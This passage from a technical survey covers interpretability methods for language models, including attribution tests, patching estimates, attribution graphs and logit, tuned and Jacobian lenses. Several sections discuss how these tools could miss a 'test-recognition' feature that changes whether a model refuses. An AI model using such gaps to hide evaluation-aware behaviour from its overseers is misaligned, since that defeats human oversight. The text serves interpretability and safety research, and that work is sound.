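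Another family of tests deletes the features with the highest attributions and measures how far the output falls. But a network may fail on a damaged image because it wasn't trained on such images, regardless of what the deleted pixels contributed. Hooker and colleagues addressed this with a remove-and-retrain test, which Sturmfels and colleagues describe. The experimenter deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the damaged images, and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new network has learned to handle the damage, a loss suggests that the deleted pixels held information needed for the task.

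But retraining produces a different network from the one under study. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution would identify the first feature, but when that feature is removed, the retrained network learns to use the second and loses no accuracy. The test would therefore count the correct attribution as a failure. It measures whether information is important in the data, while a safety claim is about how a particular model uses that information. Retraining a large language model for each attribution would also be very expensive.

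### An impossibility theorem

Even a correctly computed attribution may not answer the question someone has in mind. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what any complete and linear attribution method can reveal about a model's behaviour near an input. Such methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

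The user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by up to some distance δ from its current value. They have two candidate answers, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. They must choose between them using only the attribution. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values extending beyond δ on both sides, and the baseline, or part of the distribution of baselines, lies in that range but more than δ away.
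- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain every function that follows either candidate within δ and continues outside as a function made of two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of keeping the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the corresponding answer. A coin toss that ignores the attribution achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so no rule can guarantee doing better than guessing.

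For example, take a one-dimensional input x = 2 and a baseline of 0. Model A outputs x/2. Model B outputs x up to 1.5 and 3 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But raising x slightly from 2 increases A's output and decreases B's. The attribution depends on the model's behaviour all the way from the baseline to the input, so any behaviour near the input can be offset elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

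Strengthening a feature with a positive attribution therefore may not raise the output, and the output may still be sensitive to a feature with zero attribution. For example, even if integrated gradients with a zero-activation baseline gives a test-recognition direction a large positive score for refusal, slightly strengthening that direction could make refusal less likely.

The theorem is about the worst case, so training might still produce only models for which attributions work. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets,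 but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary training removes the problem, although the error rates do not transfer to language models because the networks were small and the image features were single pixels.

Several approaches avoid the theorem's limits. The gradient is enough for questions about a sufficiently small change, and it distinguishes the two example models, whose slopes are 0.5 and −1. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. For larger changes, the user can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs can detect whether any of ten features matters, with no false alarms and over 90 percent sensitivity. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.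 Testing a claim about one direction in an activation takes far fewer runs.

The theorem also does not affect the comparison that completeness was designed for. The attributions still sum to exactly the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, however far the input is from the baseline.

### Attribution in language models

Image researchers could treat a black picture as a valid, empty input, but a sequence of zero embeddings is not a valid, empty text. Recent work on language models also gives reasons to doubt the 2017 advice to use zero embeddings as the baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) followed the gradient along the path from zero embeddings to a real text. Near zero, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers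 to attend to early positions regardless of the words there. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. In a sentence where the word "Columbia" led a small Llama model to predict "liberal", these effects obscured "Columbia" in the integrated-gradients scores, while a plain gradient identified it.

Their own method, Jacobian Scopes, drops the baseline altogether. Let J be the Jacobian of the model's final activation with respect to one input token's embedding, and let v be a direction in that final activation. The token's influence is the length of the vector vᵀJ. To first order, this is the largest change along v that a small change of fixed size in the embedding could cause. Three choices of v answer different questions:

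- Semantic Scope uses the unembedding direction of one word, to find which tokens could most affect that word's logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change would most alter the whole set of predicted probabilities.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final activation itself, to find which tokens could most affect the model's confidence.

A single backward pass gives the scores for every token, whereas integrated gradients needed 20 times as much computation in their setup.

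Liu and colleagues tested the rankings on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using one dataset of English passages and one of translations from German. They replaced the embeddings of the 5, 10 or 20 percent highest-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded the change in the correct word's log-probability. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of the 12 comparisons, one was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other. Many of the margins were small. For Llama-3.2 1B on the English passages, Fisher Scope scored −1.32 and input × gradient −1.28, against −0.26 for a random ranking. The team chose the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods on the same passages used for the comparison, which slightly favours the Scopes.

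Replacing a token with zeros is itself a choice of baseline, so the team repeated the test with a padding token instead. The table gives some of the results. A more negative score means that the ranking found more influential tokens.

| Model and text | Replacement | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, English | Zeros | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 |
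| Llama-3.2 3B, English | Padding | −0.77 | −1.32 | −1.37 |
| Gemma-3 1B, English | Zeros | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, English | Padding | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zeros | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Padding | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.46 |

The Llama result holds when the replacement for deleted tokens changes. For Gemma-3 1B, a large gap between the methods disappears, and for Gemma-3 4B, the only clear win for integrated gradients becomes a narrow loss. That win came when the test deleted tokens by setting them to zero, and zero was also the baseline for the attributions. Sturmfels and colleagues found a similar pattern with images, where the blurred baseline did especially well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them.

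The experiment tested integrated gradients with only one baseline and 20 points per path, so it doesn't show that the method fails on language models in general. Twenty points is at the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, so numerical error may account for part of the poor result. The experiment also reduced each token's attributions to the length of a vector, which discards their signs and so loses completeness. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to choose tokens for steering, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared, on both language models and models that also process images. The Scopes' good scores show that local sensitivity can rank tokens by influence, but not that it predicts the size of an effect. In earlier experiments with Jacobians, effects were often several times larger than the derivative implied.

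Some language models have a natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens at every position. The mask token's embedding therefore represents a missing word, and the paper uses it as the baseline. The model has been trained on both ends of the path from mask embedding to word embedding, but not necessarily on the blends in between.

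The same paper points out that autoregressive models, which predict one token at a time and include most of today's chatbots, have no trained equivalent. These models never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing information. A matched prompt avoids this problem because the model can process it as ordinary text. Points on the line between the two prompts may still be unlike anything the model has seen, but the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's outputs on two real prompts.

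## Estimating the effect of an intervention from gradients

Researchers can also use a matched pair of prompts to measure how much each part of a model contributes to the difference between its two answers. The direct method is activation patching. They run the model on both prompts and store the activations, then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and record how the output changes. The component can be an MLP, a single neuron, an attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer), or the residual stream at one position. Anthropic's swap of "Soccer" for "Rugby" was a similar intervention, but it changed the activation only along chosen directions.

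Many of the experiments use indirect object identification. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the example of a prompt in which Mary and John go to the store, and which ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". In the matched prompt, a third name, such as Sally, replaces the second "John", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The output measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

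Let m be the output measure as a function of one component's activation, which is h₀ on the first prompt and h₀ + d on the second. Activation patching measures

m(h₀ + d) − m(h₀)

Patching takes one run of the model for each component. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the company's Chinchilla 70B model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

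Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the measurement with the first-order estimate

g · d

where g is the gradient of m at h₀. Two forward passes supply the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once.

Kramár and colleagues patch only the components with the largest estimates to check their effects. This catches estimates that were too high, but it can miss an important component whose estimate is close to zero, because they don't patch it. This matters most for a safety claim that some part of the model has no influence on a behaviour.

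### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights between 0 and 1. When only one token's score changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of that score.

Suppose the score is 5. The weight is sigmoid(5) = 0.993 and its gradient is 0.0066. To first order, lowering the score to 0 should reduce the weight by 5 × 0.0066 = 0.033. The weight actually falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.493, which is about 15 times the estimate.

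The error depends on which prompt supplies the gradient. At a score of 0, the gradient is 0.25, so raising the score to 5 is estimated to increase the weight by 1.25. That would take the weight to 1.75, but a weight cannot exceed 1. The estimates from the two endpoints differ by a factor of almost 40.

A low estimate can also come from effects that nearly cancel. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10 percent too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Effects can also cancel between prompts, when a component raises the output on some and lowers it on others. Kramár and colleagues avoid cancellation between prompts by taking the absolute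 value of each prompt's estimate before averaging.

### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues fix both problems in a method called AtP*. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax with the patched value and multiplies the resulting change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, this gives the exact change in the weight, −0.493, and approximates only the effect of that change on the rest of the model. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

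To deal with cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the pass that blocks the component's own layer. Suppose the model in the example has ten layers and the whole indirect effect goes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other eight passes gives 0.01. The corrected average is 1.08 / 9 = 0.12. The component no longer looks negligible, although the estimate is close to the true value of 0.10 only by luck.

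Kramár and colleagues compared each component's estimated rank with its rank under real patching on Pythia-12B. Plain attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low, and recomputing the softmax corrected most of these errors. Two of the MLP neurons that the second repair recovered had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is what cancellation would produce. Comparing ranks tests whether a method finds the right components, but not how accurately it estimates the size of their effects.

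The paper adds a statistical check for components with low estimates. Researchers patch random subsets of these components together and use the results to put an upper bound on the probability that a component with a large effect remains among them. The low estimates could be wrong, so a claim that the remaining components hardly matter needs a check of this kind.

### Edge attribution with integrated gradients

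Hanna and colleagues score the connections between components, called edges, of which the small GPT-2 model has 32,491. The plain gradient estimate for an edge multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input. Their method, EAP-IG, which is based on integrated gradients, averages that gradient over five blends of the two prompts' embeddings.

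The blends also make it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. The plain estimate fails completely for this measure. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient on the first prompt is zero for every edge, but the gradient is generally nonzero on the blended inputs.

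On six tasks, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real patching, and the plain estimate's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's error was not consistently smaller, and both methods had errors much larger than the difference between those errors. Correlation ignores scale, so it would be 1 even if every estimate were a fifth of the true effect.

Hanna and colleagues then used the scores to select a circuit, a small set of edges meant to reproduce the model's behaviour. They patched every edge outside the circuit and measured the share of the original performance that remained, which is the usual definition of faithfulness in circuit research. On subject–verb agreement, the plain estimate's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because they left out an essential edge from the input to the first MLP. On the task with Mary and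 John, circuits chosen by real patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6 when they used the logit difference.

### Relevance patching

Instead of averaging gradients over several points, relevance patching (RelP) changes the rules for computing them. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers. The estimate is still an activation difference times a vector of coefficients, and still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Three rules alter the backward pass:

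- **Normalization:** treat the denominator, which rescales the vector, as a constant.
- **Activation functions:** write the function as x times a factor that depends on x, and treat the factor as a constant.
- **Gates:** where the model multiplies two branches together, give each branch half of its usual gradient.

The first rule produces the frozen map from the earlier normalization example. That map gives the correct fall in the first output when the first coordinate is removed, but it misses the rise in the second output. The gradient understates the fall in the first output by a factor of 10.

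The second rule has a similar trade-off. SiLU, a common activation function, is x × sigmoid(x). At x = 2 its value is 1.76, its gradient is 1.09, and the constant factor under RelP is 0.88.

| New value of x | Actual change | Gradient's prediction | RelP's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.03 | −1.09 | −0.88 |
| 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| −2 | −2.00 | −4.36 | −3.52 |

RelP exactly predicts the effect of setting x to 0. The gradient is more accurate for smaller changes, and both predictions are far too large when x changes sign. Patching usually replaces an activation with another non-zero value, so RelP's accuracy in practice has to be tested experimentally.

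The gate rule fixes the double counting in the multiplication example, where the gradient times the activation (2, 1) gave 4 although the output was 2. The rule halves the gradient, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. Halving suits an MLP whose two branches both read the same residual stream. But if an intervention sets only one branch to zero, the output falls by 2, which matches the ordinary gradient estimate, and the halved estimate of 1 is too small.

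Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. The table gives some of the correlations, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
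| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP was nearly perfect for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, where attribution patching was useless. The results were weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A correlation of 0.55 means that even the best rescaling of RelP's estimates would account for only about 30 percent of the variation in the real effects. The experiment used no special rule for attention, and the paper suggests that better rules there might help. The R-lens, a variant of the J-lens, uses RelP's rules.

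### Finding and correcting bad estimates

AtP* recomputes the step immediately after a query or key, but much of the error can arise later in the network. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the main source of error is how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and that the curvature of the patched component predicts this error poorly. When they corrected the estimates for MLP neurons using only the curvature of the activation function, the error exceeded 750 percent, which was worse than with no correction.

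Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, computed through the whole downstream network:

g · d + ½ dᵀHd

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of m at h₀. Computing dᵀHd takes one additional backward pass. The size of this second term divided by the size of g · d also serves as a reliability score. A score near 1 means curvature could change the estimate by about its own size.

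For the attention weight with a score of 5, the first-order estimate was a fall of 0.033. The second-order term adds 0.082, so the reliability score is about 2.5, which clearly shows that the first-order estimate is unreliable. The corrected estimate is 0.115, still less than a quarter of the true fall of 0.493. Splitting the change into five equal steps and correcting at each step gives an estimate of 0.489.

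Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error by the range of true effects. The name task in the table is the one with Mary and John. In the factual tasks, a random word replaces one word of the prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
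| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The single correction doubled Pythia's error, because the patch moved the activation too far for the expansion to be useful. On factual recall in the larger models, even five steps left an error of about half the full range. An estimate that inaccurate may still help to choose components for real patching, but it can't support a claim about the size of an effect.

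One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest effect under real patching, but attribution patching understated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised it to 12th. In tests on Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. Almost two-thirds of the flagged components had smaller errors, so the score is more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for determining which are wrong.

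### How the methods rank

The most widely used comparison is *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits of many sizes on 12 combinations of model and task. It reports two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the full model's faithfulness of 1, and lower is better.

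In the benchmark's first results, gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which edges to keep were among the best approaches. Exact patching of every edge did not always perform best, even though it has no approximation error. One reason is that patching tests each edge separately. Suppose two components, a and b, carry the same information, both equal 1, and the output is max(a, b). Setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, but setting both to 0 lowers it by 1. A component can therefore matter even if patching it alone has no effect.

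*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that opened the benchmark to other researchers' submissions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later reported that RelP was the best attribution method on *MIB* in its tests. The version of RelP used in that paper also holds the attention weights constant. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, it did better with one backward pass than integrated gradients did with ten in almost every setting. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated it.

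A newer method, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), learns its attribution scores by training on the benchmark's tasks, and now leads on CPR. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, finds that most of this lead comes from overshoot. A circuit overshoots when it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for example because it omits components that push the other way. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 0 when everything is patched, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.33. The excess over 1 improves the circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score. However, *Slaying the Hydra* also reports that faithfulness rises slightly faster with circuit size for *Matryoshka attribution* than for its own method at default settings.

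Choosing a circuit by its faithfulness can also lead to the wrong choice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and found pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on new examples. In one group of such pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

A method that finds circuits well may still estimate the effects of single components inaccurately. Zhang and Wang found that GIM, a gradient method designed for faithful circuits, was significantly less accurate on individual components than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tasks. A claim about one component therefore needs a separate comparison with real patching for that component, even if the method ranks well on *MIB*.

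### Attribution graphs

The methods above estimate each component's effect on the output. An attribution graph also traces the intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that Anthropic uses, which turns most of the model's computation on one prompt into a linear system.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. Its units, called features, are usually inactive and often respond to a recognizable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the replacement MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder left the predicted next token unchanged on half of a diverse set of prompts that excluded easy predictions.

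For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors, and freeze the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. The resulting model reproduces every activation on that prompt exactly. Like Golden's matrices, it does so by construction, so the match is not evidence that it will respond to changes as the real model does.

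The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that decide whether each feature is active. The weight of the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the derivative of the second feature's input with respect to that activation. Because everything between the features is now linear, the weights of a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its input. The full graph may have millions of edges, so the team removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, with a drop of 20 percent in the share of behaviour explained.

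To test a graph, the team changes a feature in the real model and checks whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When the team reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the separation. The new last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give, as though the 9 had replaced the 6. If so, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

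Across many pairs of features, the graph's measure of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature on the second. The predicted sizes of effects were less reliable. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the real model and in its linearized substitute, the two responses pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew over further layers, and the predicted sizes eventually became badly wrong. The team suspects that the frozen normalization caused the errors in size.

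### What frozen attention hides

A graph computed with frozen attention weights can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the source token. In the sigmoid example, the true effect of removing the score is 0.493. The predicted effect is 0.033 without freezing and exactly 0 when the weight is frozen. RelP has the same limitation when it treats attention as constant, as Arora and colleagues' version does.

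Ameisen and colleagues found a likely case in their own results. The 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" had very little influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects where later positions attend.

A feature for test recognition could work the same way. If it led the model to attend more to suspicious details in a prompt, it might change whether the model refuses without any strong edge in the graph. The perturbation experiments would not reveal this either, because they also hold attention at its values from the original run. To detect the effect, researchers would have to change the feature and let the model recompute its attention.

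Anthropic has since extended the graphs to cover attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains these patterns through pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. This is possible because an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it splits into a sum over such pairs once normalization is frozen. The softmax is applied after the sum, so a pair that contributes 5 to a score may have a large or small effect on the attention weight, depending on the other scores.

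## Fitting and choosing a logit, tuned or Jacobian lens

A lens is a fixed map for each layer of a model. Researchers prepare it once and then apply it to activations from any text, whereas patching estimates and attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. The map replaces all later layers with one linear step. A derivative is only guaranteed to be a good approximation for small changes in activations, and a lens is used well outside that range.

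The three common lenses share one formula. For an activation h, the lens gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(M h + b))

W_U is the unembedding and norm is the model's final normalization. The lenses differ only in the matrix M and the constant vector b.

| Lens | M | b | Source of M and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity matrix | 0 | No fitting |
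| Tuned lens | Learned matrix A | Learned | Training to match the model's final prediction |
| J-lens | Averaged Jacobian J̄ | 0 | Derivatives averaged over about 1,000 texts |

When b is 0, normalization removes the scale of h, so the logit lens and the J-lens rank words but don't show how strong an activation is. For the same reason, multiplying J̄ by a constant, as Hernandez and colleagues had to do with their Jacobians, would make no difference.

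In some models, the final normalization also adds a constant vector, which raises the scores of the same words in every reading. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post, measured this effect in GPT-2 small. The constant's contribution to a token's score correlated at 0.656 with the log of the token's frequency. Subtracting the constant at the first layer worsened the median rank of the correct next token from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A lens can therefore score well on next-token prediction partly by ranking common words highly.

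### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. The lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation as though that activation were the final one.

Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as deleting the later layers. The final activation equals the activation h at an earlier layer plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. Near the output, the later layers add little, so the approximation is good. At earlier layers, zero is an arbitrary replacement value, like a zero baseline in attribution. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each the score of one word, and the later layers add (0, 3) on every text. An activation of (2, 1) then becomes (2, 4), so the model picks the second word, but the logit lens ranks the first word highest.

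The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and poorly on several other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they also compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with the average the model gives it. These two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

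A lens that uses the final layer's coordinates at every layer can also misread earlier layers, because a model can represent the same feature differently at different layers. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of variation among activations changed steadily with depth, and two unusually large dimensions appeared at layer 4.

### Training a tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both faults. The constant b represents the average of what the later layers add, and the matrix A converts one layer's coordinates to the final layer's.

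Belrose and colleagues started A at the identity, so training began from the logit lens. They ran the model on ordinary text with its weights fixed, and adjusted A and b to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's. They trained each lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or roughly 66 million tokens in total.

Because the target is not the word that actually came next, training does not reward the lens for learning facts about the text that the model has missed. Probes trained on true labels can learn such facts. Keeping the model's unembedding also makes the lens much smaller. With activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, A has about 17 million entries, while a new unembedding for the layer would have 205 million.

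A lens often remains usable after further training of the model. Belrose and colleagues fitted one lens to LLaMA 13B and another to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, then tested both on Vicuna. On general web text, the LLaMA lens diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than Vicuna's own lens did. On a set of conversations, they found no significant difference between the two. It is therefore practical to use one lens to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, though the test measured how well the lens predicted Vicuna's output, not whether it would find a property that fine-tuning had hidden.

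### Fitting a J-lens

The J-lens uses derivatives instead of training. As Yan and colleagues write it, the matrix for one layer is

J̄ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t)

where t is the position of the activation and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over both positions and over all the texts. Including later positions allows the lens to pick up concepts that the model may mention several words from now.

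One backward pass gives the derivatives of one number in the final activation with respect to the activations at every earlier layer and position. Fitting a Jacobian lens to a model with 4,096 numbers per activation therefore takes 4,096 passes per text, or about 4 million for 1,000 texts, although software can run many of them together. The same passes supply the matrices for all layers, and using the fitted lens takes only matrix multiplications.

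Each token then has its own direction at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes it as

v = J̄ᵀ u

where u is the token's row of the unembedding, after multiplication by the fixed weights in the final normalization. A small step d in the activation changes the token's score by v · d on average over the texts. (This leaves out the part of normalization that rescales the vector.) The statement is exact for the average, but it may be badly wrong for any one text.

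*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports two checks of its code that take little compute. Replacing J̄ with the identity should reproduce the logit lens, and it did exactly. The computed derivatives also matched the effect of tiny changes in the real network to within a relative error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. These checks can rule out programming errors, but correct code can still produce an uninformative lens.

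The choice of positions mattered a lot in that experiment. The first tokens of a text often have abnormal activations, partly because of attention sinks. The table shows the average rank of the correct next token in early layers of GPT-2 small with the first positions excluded from the fit.

| Positions left out | Average of the median ranks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,320 |
| 16 | 1,937 |
| 32 | 408 |

Even the best of these lenses predicted the next token worse than the logit lens. The post used at most 150 texts and two small models, and the J-lens is not meant for next-token prediction. But because one setting made a twentyfold difference, a J-lens result is hard to interpret unless its author reports which positions went into the average.

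The number of texts seems to matter less. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. It compared layers by how similarly they arrange the tokens' directions relative to one another. One prompt was enough to separate early layers from late ones, and 100 prompts gave nearly the same result as 1,000. This comparison covers the whole vocabulary, so it could miss large errors in a few directions. Researchers can check the direction for a single word, such as "test", by fitting two lenses on separate halves of the texts and comparing that word's direction in each.

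### What the average keeps

Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total, especially in later layers. Some of these dominant pairs linked a position to itself or to a near neighbour. Others involved a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The average Jacobian, J̄, is therefore weighted towards what the model is about to write and towards those special positions. One proposed improvement to the lens is to leave out the weaker pairs.

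An average of matrices can also behave unlike any of the matrices in it. Rotating a vector by 60 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise keeps its length, but the average of the two rotation matrices halves a vector's length without rotating it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the singular values of averaged Jacobians looked very different from those of individual Jacobians in four open language models. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions.

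Their theory describes which directions survive averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the length of J̄v is the product of three numbers:

- **Magnitude:** the average size of the effect that a small step along v has on the final activations.
- **Lag coherence:** how far the effects at different later positions point the same way, from 0 to 1.
- **Context coherence:** how far the effects in different texts point the same way, from 0 to 1.

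Suppose one direction has magnitude 1, and its lag coherence and context coherence are both 0.9. Its strength in the lens is 0.81. A second direction has magnitude 5 and the same lag coherence, but a context coherence of 0.1. Its strength is only 0.45, although its typical effect is five times as large. Similarly, if recognising a test pushed a model towards refusal in some settings and towards compliance in others, the effects would partly cancel in the average, and the lens could give a weak reading for test recognition even if its effects were strong.

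In the four open models, the leading J-lens directions scored higher than random directions on all three measures. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences generated from three hidden variables. In one version, the variables moved around a ring of eight states at different speeds, so their effects at later positions cancelled to different degrees. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every training run at the first layer, and in all but one run at the second. When the variables differed in how much their meaning depended on context, the order again matched the prediction, but the readings were noisier. The tests on full-sized language models used only one dataset, one layer and one range of later positions.

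### The J-space

The J-lens gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary, and there are usually many more tokens than numbers in an activation. Without restrictions, some weighted sum of these directions could reproduce almost any activation, so we would learn nothing about the activation's content from finding one. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few token directions, with no negative weights. The part of an activation in the J-space is the vector in this set closest to the activation.

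For example, suppose there are two token directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one may be used at a time. The nearest J-space vector to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which has 90 percent of the activation's squared length. For the activation (−3, 1), the nearest is (0, 1), which has only 10 percent, because the weights cannot be negative. The J-space is therefore not a linear subspace, even though each token's direction is a linear readout.

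In the models Gurnee and colleagues studied, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of activation variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction's share of the variance has no fixed relation to its strength in the lens. Suppose an activation has two components, with variances of 99 and 1, and the output depends only on the second. The Jacobian then points entirely along the second component, which accounts for 1 percent of the variance.

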